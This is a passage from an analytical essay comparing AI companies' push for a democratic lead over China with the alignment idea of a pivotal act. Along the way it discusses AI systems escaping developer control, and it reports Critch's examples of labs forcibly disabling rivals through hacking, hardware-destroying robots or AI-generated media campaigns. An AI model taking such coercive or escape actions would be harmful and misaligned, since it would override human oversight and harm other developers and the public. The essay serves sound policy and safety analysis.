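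A second estimate is that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This ratio is lower than the one between Nvidia and Huawei, but it compares the compute available to each country's developers rather than what two companies manufacture. Both estimates are forecasts. The Huawei figures rely on the companies' production plans, and the 11-fold advantage depends on the government adopting the policies that Anthropic recommends.

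The paper gives technical reasons why China cannot quickly catch up in chip manufacturing. Chinese companies have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest circuits on advanced chips. They also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls began, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the controls did not cause the effort. It takes China's continuing difficulties as a sign that more money will not soon make the effort succeed.

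Anthropic has to explain why Chinese models are only months behind if democracies have such a large advantage in compute. The paper's explanation is that Chinese developers rely on American technology they are not supposed to have. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Distillation also lets laboratories copy abilities that they could not afford to develop.

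Another possible explanation is that Chinese researchers have learned to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic accepts that they are innovating, but thinks a shortage of compute slows this work too. It also quotes Chinese executives who call the shortage their main constraint.

If smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation account for most of China's progress, stopping them should make the gap in models much wider, but stricter controls will achieve less if most of the progress comes from efficient research. The paper does not derive its target of 12 to 24 months from the compute figures, so the target is best understood as Anthropic's judgement of what the policies could achieve.

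### Two scenarios for 2028

The paper describes two possible futures, which differ mainly in what American policymakers do in 2026.

| | Democracies have a commanding lead | China is almost level |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Enforcement increasingly prevents smuggling and foreign access | China buys, smuggles and rents them |
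| Use of AI around the world | Most of the world economy runs on American AI | Cheaper Chinese systems spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their systems and keep Chinese hackers out more often | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the first scenario, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead also reinforces itself. Countries prefer to work with whoever has the best AI, so the coalition and the market for American products grow, and scientists move to where the most advanced work is. The United States can then use its position to encourage China to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

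In the second scenario, which Anthropic wants to avoid, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, close to the gap that Anthropic described in May 2026. China gains the advantage because its companies and armed forces adopt AI faster and because it sells "good enough" systems cheaply abroad. A small lead would therefore not be enough for Anthropic's purposes, even if democracies never lost it.

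Anthropic chose the two scenarios to show the effect of particular policies. Neither includes an agreement between the United States and China to stop short of the most dangerous systems, which would make the lead less necessary, or an American model that escapes its developers' control, which would make the lead much less valuable.

The first scenario demands less of China than the entente passage does. In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition's adversaries to eventually give up competing with democracies. The 2026 paper advocates American influence over Beijing but does not make anything conditional on China's withdrawal from the competition. It says that Anthropic supports discussions with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that these are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

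### What Anthropic asks governments to do

To stop China from getting restricted technology, Anthropic wants governments to spend more on catching smugglers, restrict the use of chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance.

The paper also proposes action against distillation. Congress could clarify that distilling a model without permission is illegal, and the government could help American laboratories share information about attempts. Anthropic expects chip controls to help too, because a laboratory still needs compute to train a model on the outputs it has copied.

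Finally, it calls on the US government to promote American AI abroad. If other countries build their services on American chips and models now, Chinese companies will have fewer places to sell theirs.

All of these policies would be good for Anthropic's business. They would weaken its Chinese competitors, protect its models from copying and help it find foreign customers. The company's estimates of the danger and of the policies' likely effects therefore need independent checking. Its commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and chip controls would still matter if Anthropic did not exist.

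### A competition without a finish line

Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest with no final winner, and writes in its paper that calling it a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It identifies four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and each country's ability to remain politically stable while AI changes its economy. The quality of models matters most, but a country could lead on quality and fall behind overall if its rival adopted AI more effectively.

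Other language in the same paper suggests a more final outcome. The paper calls 2026 a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and says the chance to secure the lead may come once in a generation. It predicts that an advantage in compute will grow into "a durable lead in AI itself".

These statements are compatible. Anthropic thinks the opportunity to open a wide gap will soon pass, but the contest between democracies and authoritarian states will continue afterwards. Democracies that took the opportunity would have to keep enforcing controls, building data centres and winning customers. But the more a lead reinforces itself, the less a rival can do to change the result, so the contest may at some point be decided even if it never formally ends.

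### OpenAI's version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for a democratic lead three months before Amodei did. In his July 2024 *Washington Post* opinion article, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, he called for American companies to adopt strong security measures so that "our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models". He presented a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads its benefits and give other people access to it. In the other, governments or movements with different values use AI to "cement and expand their power" (quoted in Losey 2024, *The Future of AI*).

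The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* summarised Altman's four proposals as better security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade policy for AI, and new ways of agreeing global norms. Partnerships between government and industry would build the infrastructure, giving American companies more computing power. Altman told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" and that neither Washington nor the state governments were taking the matter seriously enough.

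Altman and Amodei agree on who should lead and on the need for a coalition, but Altman put more weight on building and sharing AI than on holding China back. Altman's security measures would keep others from stealing American models, whereas the first step of Amodei's entente includes cutting off adversaries' chips. Altman's op-ed did ask for clear export controls, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. But his four proposals don't include gaining military superiority or setting a point at which rivals would have to give up competing.

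The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress to require safe AI, thought that security and export controls were necessary but not sufficient. Its objection applies to any version of the strategy that focuses on which country builds powerful AI, because keeping a model from adversaries does not make the model itself safe.

### The strategy as an argument

Amodei and Anthropic make the fullest case for a democratic lead, though they spread it over several texts. Its main premises are these:

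1. **Powerful AI may arrive within a few years.** Governments therefore have little time to influence who gets it first.
2. **A state with much better AI could dominate states without it.** Defending against powerful AI would require AI of similar ability.
3. **Authoritarian control of the best AI would be especially dangerous.** Rulers could repress their people without relying on other people to carry out their orders, and might extend that control abroad.
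4. **Broad agreements to hold back are unlikely to work in time.** Amodei describes himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for preventing biological weapons.
5. **Compute limits how quickly China can advance, and democracies control most of the supply.** Export controls and action against distillation can therefore widen the gap.
6. **A wide lead is safer than a close race.** It gives democracies time to make rules and reduces the pressure to release untested models.
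7. **A lead can become lasting influence.** Better AI attracts allies, deters attacks and gives other governments a reason to accept the coalition's terms.
8. **The leading democracies can be trusted with the advantage, provided that they accept limits.** Their companies must also be able to keep the AI they build under control.

AI companies that call for a democratic lead argue that democracies should build powerful AI quickly, keep authoritarian rivals well behind, and use their advantage to decide the terms on which the rest of the world gets the technology.

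## Three ways the two ideas could be the same

Someone who says the democratic lead is a pivotal act under another name could mean one of three things. They could mean that the companies' plan meets the definition of a pivotal act (identity). They could mean that people reach both plans by the same argument, though the plans differ in actors and means (shared structure). Or they could mean that AI companies took the idea from alignment researchers and renamed it (descent).

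These claims need different evidence. Comparing the plan with the definition is enough to test identity, whatever the plan's supporters call it. Testing for shared structure requires setting out both arguments and checking whether the same premises play the same role in each. It doesn't require evidence of contact, since two groups could reach the same argument independently. Descent is a historical claim, so it needs documents or testimony connecting the people who wrote the companies' plan with the earlier idea. Resemblance is not enough, because both groups could have borrowed from somebody else.

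No well-known author appears to have said outright that the companies' plans are a form of pivotal act, and no defender of the companies appears to have denied it. The closest examples are a few comments on alignment forums, where participants have applied the term to a scenario in which the American government uses AGI to sabotage Chinese AI projects. That scenario goes well beyond anything Anthropic has proposed. We therefore have to piece the charge together from related criticisms by people who call the companies' strategy a race, a delusion or a bid for hegemony.

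### An export control, a lead and a coalition that contains its rivals

The November 2026 American rule on overseas data centres is a typical export control. Officials can enforce it without powerful AI, so it is not a pivotal act in the strict sense. In the loose sense, a pivotal act need not involve AI, but it must move humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. The rule does not do that. It makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent chips, but they keep the chips they own, and American laboratories, which are ahead and so may build a dangerous system first, can continue as before.

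A supporter might reply that the rule will lengthen the American lead, which will give democracies time to regulate AI and so prevent a catastrophe. This may be true, but Arbital warns against using such indirect reasoning to call something a pivotal act. People can also support chip controls without accepting the strategy they are part of. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes.

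The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants is harder to classify, because a lead is a position and not an action. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks people who favour racing what they would do after building AGI a year or two before China. It lists some possibilities:

- hack Chinese AI programmes as much as possible without starting a nuclear war
- lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland
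- share or license the technology to buy China off
- do nothing, and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% until China catches up

Hacking or air strikes might be a pivotal act if they ended the danger and left the world in a good state. Licensing the technology would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, though it might keep the peace. Doing nothing would only postpone the problem. The essay also rejects the answer that the AGIs will find a solution, since they might only propose plans the leader had already refused to carry out.

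Anthropic's answer is to use the lead to repair software, write rules and bargain with China. It also expects the lead to grow, so China might not catch up after a year. But neither bargaining nor a growing lead ends the acute risk period unless the bargain includes reliable limits on dangerous AI that also cover American companies.

A lead could also make a peaceful pivotal act possible. In Arbital's example, fifty uploaded researchers do a century of work in less than four days. AI researchers could do as much during a 12-month lead if they worked on alignment 100 times as fast as people do. The AI population that Amodei imagines thinks ten times as fast as people, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow 10 to 20 years of research, with far more than fifty researchers. If these researchers solved alignment and found a way to protect everyone from developers who ignored the solution, that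 would clearly be pivotal. The companies would have to use much of their computing power for this work instead of for products and more capable models, and Anthropic's paper does not propose this.

In the third case, a coalition uses its dominance in AI to contain every rival, so that nobody outside it can build powerful AI without its permission. This closely resembles a pivotal act, because the coalition uses powerful AI to stop other developers and the result could last as long as the coalition stays ahead. It would have much the same power over other people's computing as whoever controlled Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines.

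Even this coalition would not necessarily have performed a pivotal act. If it stopped every foreign project but let several of its own companies keep building systems they might not be able to control, the danger would remain, though fewer people could cause it. To perform a pivotal act, the coalition would have to limit its own developers as strictly as everyone else's. It would also have to use its power well, since a coalition that prevented extinction and then became a tyranny would not have secured a good outcome.

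Amodei's 2024 essay, in which adversaries eventually give up competing, comes closer to this case than Anthropic's later paper does, but it doesn't say what the coalition should do if they refuse. The two ideas are therefore different when the plan is export controls or a lead that nobody has yet used. When the plan is a coalition that contains its adversaries, the two are the same only if the coalition also controls itself.

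### The two arguments side by side

The arguments for the two plans have more in common than the plans themselves.

| Question | Argument for a pivotal act | Argument for a democratic lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who else will build powerful AI? | Several developers, soon after the first | Authoritarian states, within months unless democracies slow them down |
| What is the main danger? | An AI that its developers cannot control | An AI that an authoritarian government controls |
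| Can agreement prevent it? | No, because somebody will always refuse or cheat | Probably not in time |
| What can the leader do? | Use powerful AI to stop everyone else | Use better AI to deter rivals, attract allies and set terms |
| Are ordinary measures enough? | No, the leader needs a powerful AI | They can widen the lead now |
| What must the leader control? | One AI, well enough for one limited task | Every powerful AI that its companies build |
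| Why trust the leader? | It will do only what ends the danger | Democracies will accept limits on their power |

Both arguments assume that nobody can stop the AI race. Yudkowsky thought a careless laboratory would overtake a careful one. In thezvi's reading of his latest essay, Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless, and concludes that Anthropic should continue. Both men also assume that whoever wins the race can do things that later arrivals cannot undo.

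The two ideas are mainly meant to prevent different dangers. Yudkowsky fears an AI that kills everyone, and it makes no difference to him whether it comes from California or Shanghai. An American victory would not prevent this if the American AI escaped. For Amodei and others who want a democratic lead, it matters a great deal where the AI comes from. They consider a Chinese system that works perfectly one of the worst outcomes, because a perfectly aligned AI could still obey a dictator.

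This is a difference of degree. When Amodei listed what he would worry about if a "country of geniuses" appeared in a data centre, he put the AI's own intentions first, terrorists and other destructive users second, and a dictator or company using it to seize power third. The order may not be a ranking, but he clearly takes uncontrolled AI seriously. The danger of an AI seizing power and the danger of people using one to do so also have the same cause. As thezvi points out, if an AI is capable of taking over the world, anyone who can control that AI is capable of it too.

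The arguments differ more over ordinary measures. Yudkowsky said that no weak act could be pivotal, so his plan achieves nothing until somebody has aligned a very capable AI. Governments can start on a democratic lead immediately, by catching smugglers and restricting chip sales, and can benefit from partial success. This makes the companies' strategy much easier to adopt, and lets governments do so without ever deciding whether to go as far as containing every rival.

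Some objections weaken only one of the two arguments. In 2025 Amodei wrote that even if American and Chinese AI were equally good, China might put more talent and money into military uses and take a "commanding lead" in everything. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of China's technology policy, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, arguing that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy. China has strong cloud computing companies, for example, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. The American military is probably also better at using private technology firms. If Ding is right, democracies could manage with a smaller lead than Anthropic recommends. Yudkowsky's argument would not change, because an escaped AI does not depend on a government adopting it well.

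Both arguments depend on the leader being able to control what it builds, but they need different kinds of control. A pivotal act requires one project to control one system for one task, and that system would have to work on its first real attempt. A democratic lead requires several competing companies to keep control of many systems in everyday use for as long as the lead lasts.

Small risks add up over that time. If, for illustration, four companies each had an independent 2% chance every year of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one losing control within ten years would be about 55%. But the chances might not be independent. Amodei warns that AI companies train and align their systems in similar ways, so the same flaw might affect all of them. If the four companies always failed together, the ten-year risk would fall to about 18%, but a failure would leave no company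 with a trustworthy AI to use against the dangerous ones.

### Tegmark's "entente delusion" and the replies

Tegmark attacked this premise of control in *The Hopium Wars*, soon after Amodei published the entente passage. Its full title calls the strategy "the AGI Entente Delusion". He reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", but he did not name them.

Tegmark argued that, ethics aside, this "suicide race" is against America's own interests, because if the West pursues the strategy, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to win. He thought an eternal *1984* with a non-human Big Brother was more likely than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hoped for.

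His pessimism about control came from the state of alignment research, which his group at MIT had worked on since 2017. He wrote that most of the work on language models teaches them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, programming tools and other software, and he thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

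Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, since it would want the winner to keep control even if it lost the race itself. One commenter gave a more innocent reason for secrecy, which was that explaining in detail how to align an AI agent requires explaining how to build it. The commenter had kept quiet for fear of speeding up the race, but thought there were decent plans for aligning AI agents and so did not think the race was clearly suicidal.

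Another commenter, Noosphere89, answered the challenge with a plan to train AI on large amounts of artificial data about human values before it became capable enough to deceive its trainers. Tegmark objected that the plan included no proof and no numerical limit on the risk, although regulators require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failure per hour. Noosphere89 replied that formal proofs about AGI were impractical and unnecessary, and that several imperfect layers of protection would be enough. Their underlying disagreement was about how much evidence somebody needs before building AGI, a question the case for a democratic lead leaves open.

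Noosphere89 also suggested that people like Amodei were more afraid of permanent authoritarianism than of losing control. The guess was that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5–25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody did anything to prevent it, at 50–75%. A third commenter pointed out that the two probabilities are connected:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

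Suppose two people agree that permanent authoritarianism is 80% likely if people keep control. One thinks there is a 75% chance of keeping control, which makes the overall chance of permanent authoritarianism 60%. The other thinks there is only a 10% chance of keeping control, which makes the overall chance 8%. They would choose opposite policies even though they have the same opinion of dictators.

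Tegmark replied that even someone who feared authoritarianism much more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He thought both countries could continue to deter each other from conquest in the meantime.

Several commenters doubted that this followed. One wrote that whether the United States should race depends on how likely AGI is to take over, how bad Chinese control of AGI would be for Americans, and whether China would race anyway. Suppose, for example, that an American official values American control of AGI at 100 points, Chinese control at 20, a world without AGI at 60, and a takeover by AI at zero. Suppose also that whoever builds AGI has a 70% chance of losing control of it.

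- If China will build AGI regardless, staying out is worth 6 points (30% of 20). Racing and winning is worth 30 points (30% of 100), so the official should race in spite of the likely disaster.
- If China would stay out too, staying out is worth 60 points and racing is a serious mistake.
- If China will build AGI regardless but a race would raise the risk of losing control to 95%, racing is worth only 5 points, and staying out is slightly better.

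Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest if China would hold back too or if racing itself makes AGI much more dangerous. He gave reasons to believe both, but he did not show how likely either was.

A commenter called Akash asked what Tegmark would recommend if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible. Tegmark answered that each government would ban uncontrollable AGI once it understood that such a system would remove it from power. He did not name any circumstances in which he would support the entente. Others objected that leaders might accept some risk of losing control if the alternative was defeat, and that a government could regulate consumer products while secretly developing AGI for its military.

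Tegmark wanted countries to develop controllable AI instead, which he called "tool AI". Governments would approve it as they approve drugs and aircraft, and would forbid AGI until its developers could give numerical guarantees of safety. Commenters found the definition confusing, since most people think a "tool" does not act on its own. They also worried that a controllable assistant could help somebody build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would have to ban completely unrestricted assistants.

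The most serious objection to his alternative was about enforcement. One commenter expected better algorithms and hardware to make AGI possible in small private data centres, and then on ordinary home computers, within about ten years. To maintain a ban, governments would eventually have to inspect each other's secret military sites and confiscate powerful personal computers. This is essentially why Yudkowsky thinks agreements only postpone the deadline. It is also a problem for a democratic lead based on chips, because export controls matter less as developers need fewer chips.

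Tegmark also relied partly on pressure. He expected that once the United States and China had adopted safety standards, they would have an incentive for "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". His plan would also let the strongest countries decide what everyone else may build, although neither country would have to build AGI first.

*The Hopium Wars* never mentions pivotal acts, but its main criticism also applies to them, because nobody can safely use a powerful AI to stop other developers without knowing how to control it. Yudkowsky would agree, as he did not think anyone was on course to learn how to do this.

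### Where the companies' idea came from

If the companies had renamed a pivotal act, people there might still have used the old name in private. The private names that Tegmark reported come from power politics, not from MIRI. This is at most weak evidence against a renaming, because the names are hearsay from an opponent of the plan.

There are better reasons to suspect a connection. The people who worked on alignment knew the founders of Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who debated Bostrom's ideas in Grace's reading group in 2014, published a paper with Amodei in 2017 on training AI with human feedback and later became a trustee of Anthropic. Amodei still counts the company among "safety advocates". In about 2019, while working at OpenAI, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This strategy of getting ahead and then being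 careful is close to what MIRI had recommended, and it did not depend on a contest between democracies and China.

The vocabulary overlaps too. In the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang wrote that Silicon Valley's opinions about AI made more sense to him once he learned Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei's list of dangers includes an actor who uses AI to gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole", which is very similar to Bostrom's definition.

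This is fairly good evidence that the companies' leaders got some of their beliefs about being first from the same books and conversations as alignment researchers, but much weaker evidence that they adopted the idea of a pivotal act. Someone can learn from Bostrom that a lead might be decisive without accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion that somebody must use it to stop every other developer. Critch, who knew both communities, wrote in 2022 that the successful laboratories did not endorse pivotal acts.

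Most of the strategy also has an obvious source in Cold War policy, and an official who had never heard of AI alignment could have assembled nearly all of it from those precedents. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, much as export controls now keep chips from China. Amodei took the name "entente" from RAND, which advised the American military throughout that period, and his own comparisons are with Atoms for Peace and the fall of the Soviet Union.

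Anthropic uses this language when it speaks to governments. Testifying on the company's behalf in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told senators that their decisions would determine whether advanced AI was built under the rule of law or in authoritarian states. Chhabra criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to extend America's lead, and focused mainly on access to advanced chips. A company might choose familiar terms for senators whatever its private reasoning, so the testimony is better evidence of how Anthropic presents the strategy than of where the company got it.

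People who do not seem to have drawn on alignment researchers' ideas make the same argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America cannot pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Bessent's claim is as absolute as anything in *AGI Ruin*, but he was using it to reject a slowdown.

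Commercial interest is another possible source. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day published a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*, telling the new president "America Must Win the AI War". A company that sells AI has good reason to spread this message even if its leaders have never worried about extinction. Commercial interest helps to explain why the argument spread so widely, but not why Amodei already believed in getting ahead before Washington took much interest.

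The two ideas may also resemble each other because both draw partly on the early nuclear age. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow while only the United States had nuclear weapons. His plan was very like a pivotal act, because it would have used a temporary monopoly to prevent anyone else from getting the same weapon. The essay says the plan might have preserved American supremacy in theory but was never going to happen. American leaders instead tried to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, deny it technology and win allies, which is roughly what AI companies now recommend for China. Without a document or a witness to show that anyone at these companies had a pivotal act in mind, this shared origin explains the resemblance at least as well as the idea that they renamed it.

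## Who acts: one company, one state or many parties

In the best-known pivotal acts, a single laboratory builds the first safe AGI and uses it to stop everyone else. A democratic lead takes many more people: engineers to build the models, legislators to pass export controls, officials to catch smugglers, and allied governments to do the same. A plan with this many participants can still be unilateral. The word can mean acting without one's own government, without the other states the action affects, or without the public, and a plan may be unilateral in one of these senses but not in another.

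| Action | Does the actor's government agree? | Do the affected states agree? | Does the public have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory secretly uses AGI to disable its competitors' chips | No | No | No |
| A company persuades Congress to tighten export controls | Yes | China does not | Through American elections |
| A coalition of democracies sets terms for everyone else | Yes | Only the members | Through elections in member countries |
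| The United States and China agree on limits | Yes | Only those two | Through American elections |
| A company delays its own next model | It has no need to ask | It has no need to ask | No |

A company that lobbies for export controls does not bypass its government, because officials can refuse. But the controls are still imposed unilaterally on China, however many democracies join. Even an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be unilateral towards everyone else. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if those two powers set the pace. The number of countries taking part does not settle whether voters in one country can legitimately authorise decisions for people in another.

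When Anthropic says it is adopting a safety measure "unilaterally", it means only that it will not wait for its competitors. Such a promise binds nobody else, so it has little in common with a pivotal act.

### The laboratory that Critch had in mind

Critch's two 2022 posts are about the laboratory in the first row of the table. He kept meeting people on the fringes of the effective altruism movement who thought that a team with safe AGI should "forcibly (even if nonviolently)" shut down all other AGI projects. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen were serious when he pressed them.

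By "forcibly" he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. He gave four examples:

- hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data
- releasing tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware without directly hurting anyone
- generating mass media campaigns that shut competitors down by legal means
- demonstrating one of these powers and telling competitors to stop "or else"

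Critch argued that merely intending to do such things would harm a laboratory years before it could do them. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew and people left for other jobs, its members would also find it harder to trust that they were all on the same side, and a new employee who voiced an ordinary outsider's opinion might seem about to betray the plan. In his second post, Critch imagined a chief executive who has hired people prepared to cross other companies' boundaries for the greater good, and who must wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on him.

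If it eventually got a powerful technology, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Those competitors would probably have heard about the plan from former staff. Fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, they would race harder and take more risks.

Critch also thought that the argument for the plan was invalid. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects kept running, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But the plan's supporters said this would happen if *the first group* let the other projects continue, and Critch would have said if *the world* let them continue. He argued that a company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate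 the technology, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

Critch thought that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was building one unsafely. But he objected to AGI companies developing them. This leaves room for one or more governments to take actions that he would not want a laboratory even to plan.

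### Which objections apply to a coalition of states

Critch's point about doing everything alone does not apply to the democratic lead. Anthropic takes its evidence to governments and asks them to act, which is close to what Critch recommended. Export controls also use none of his four forceful methods, since a country that refuses to sell a chip has not broken into anyone's property. Lobbying comes closest to those methods, because Critch counted a machine-generated campaign as force even if its aim was legal. Ordinary lobbying is different as long as people do it and officials can check what they hear. It would be much harder to distinguish from such a campaign if a company used a superhumanly persuasive AI to lobby for controls on its competitors.

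The damage to trust inside an organisation is also a smaller problem for states. Armies and intelligence services employ many people who accept an adversarial attitude to foreign governments, and they use laws, ranks and oversight to stop them from acting on their own. The members of a coalition, however, may suspect the strongest member of keeping most of the benefits.

Two of the objections apply to a coalition almost as strongly as to a single laboratory. A coalition that openly seeks military superiority gives the excluded states reason to fear it and to race, as a laboratory with a secret plan would give its competitors. A coalition that expects to lose its lead in a year or two will also feel the same pressure to use it in time. Critch's case is therefore stronger against the coalition's attitude to the states it excludes than against the way it makes decisions.

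### Pivotal processes

In his second post, Critch argued that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but many people and institutions should make it together. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if various states and companies designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

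He expected a process to be safer because it would change the world piece by piece. He also expected it to be easier in some ways, since nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone. He admitted that it would involve many coordination problems, and he did not predict that humanity would solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded gentle only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. This is a fair challenge to the example, because a network that can switch off any computer on Earth would give its operators enormous power, even if forty governments installed it. Critch would presumably reply that forty governments can restrain one another in a way that one laboratory cannot restrain itself.

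Another commenter worried that extra participants would slow down the most careful project, which would already be slower than its reckless competitors. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration holding up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone but did much more harm by leaving people without tests. A committee might likewise make its own project safer while raising the overall chance of a disaster. A critic of pivotal acts guessed that deliberately planned ones had about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. The commenter later gave the same odds that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will have saved it. Neither explained how he got the number.

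A commenter on the first post suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. A person who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler who already governed the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of each. In these terms, a pivotal act relies mostly on technical ability, while a democratic lead relies on both.

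The democratic lead resembles a pivotal process in how it divides the work. Chip companies, laboratories, legislatures and allied governments each do a part, and no part changes the whole world at once. But in Critch's example, the governments install the devices in their own territory, so their own companies are subject to them. In a democratic lead, the main restrictions fall on a country that has no part in deciding them. Safety depends on how many participants could say no, rather than on how many there are. For example, the American rule on overseas data centres binds operators in many countries, but one government department wrote it.

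### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five laboratories could each disable all the others' chips, and that doing so would in fact be a disaster. All five mean well and think carefully, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. The act happens if even one of them makes this mistake:

P(at least one acts) = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten laboratories, the figure is 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the decision falls to the most optimistic member, who is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. This happens even when everyone has good motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise anyone in this position to be less willing to act than their own judgement suggests, and to give weight to the fact that others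 who could have acted have chosen not to.

Now suppose that three of the five must agree before anything happens. The chance that at least three make the same mistake is:

P(three or more agree) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This is the best argument for preferring a coalition to a laboratory, but it assumes that the five governments make their mistakes independently, and allied governments do not. They share intelligence, and many of them would rely on the same few AI companies to tell them what a rival's systems can do. Suppose that half of each government's risk of error comes from a common source, so that there is a 5% chance that one false report misleads all five. The chance of a wrong majority then rises to about 5%, six times what it would be if their mistakes were independent. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, the same as for a single government.

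Shared interests have a similar effect. If five governments would all gain from dominating a sixth, they are likely to err in the same direction when judging whether to do it. Their agreement is therefore a poor check on an act that might hurt only outsiders, though it is a useful check on one that might hurt the five themselves. Giving the sixth government a vote would make the result more informative, but it might make agreement impossible.

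The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when every member has a veto. If the act is good, and each of the five members has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a rule of unanimity blocks it 41% of the time. The commenter who disliked committees was worried about this error. On the same assumptions, a majority rule keeps the chance of blocking a good act and the chance of approving a bad one each below 1%, but only if a member that loses the vote cannot go ahead anyway. In practice one state would probably control most of the advanced AI. Unless its partners could stop it, their votes would only be advisory, and the relevant risk would be the 10% chance that this one state is wrong.

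### What companies have promised each other

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would have reduced the number of competitors without coercion. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

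The charter clause would give the leader time for safety work, which is why MIRI wanted a lead, without requiring the leader to do anything to its rivals. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges whether the condition has been met. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the company winning the AI race, and Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028. Someone who took both claims seriously could argue that the condition was close to being met. OpenAI does not appear to have said so, and it can always answer that Anthropic is not far enough ahead or not careful enough.

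People inside the companies have since asked governments to provide what such promises lack. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown. They asked a government to acquire that ability, much as Critch had hoped people in their position would.

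### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

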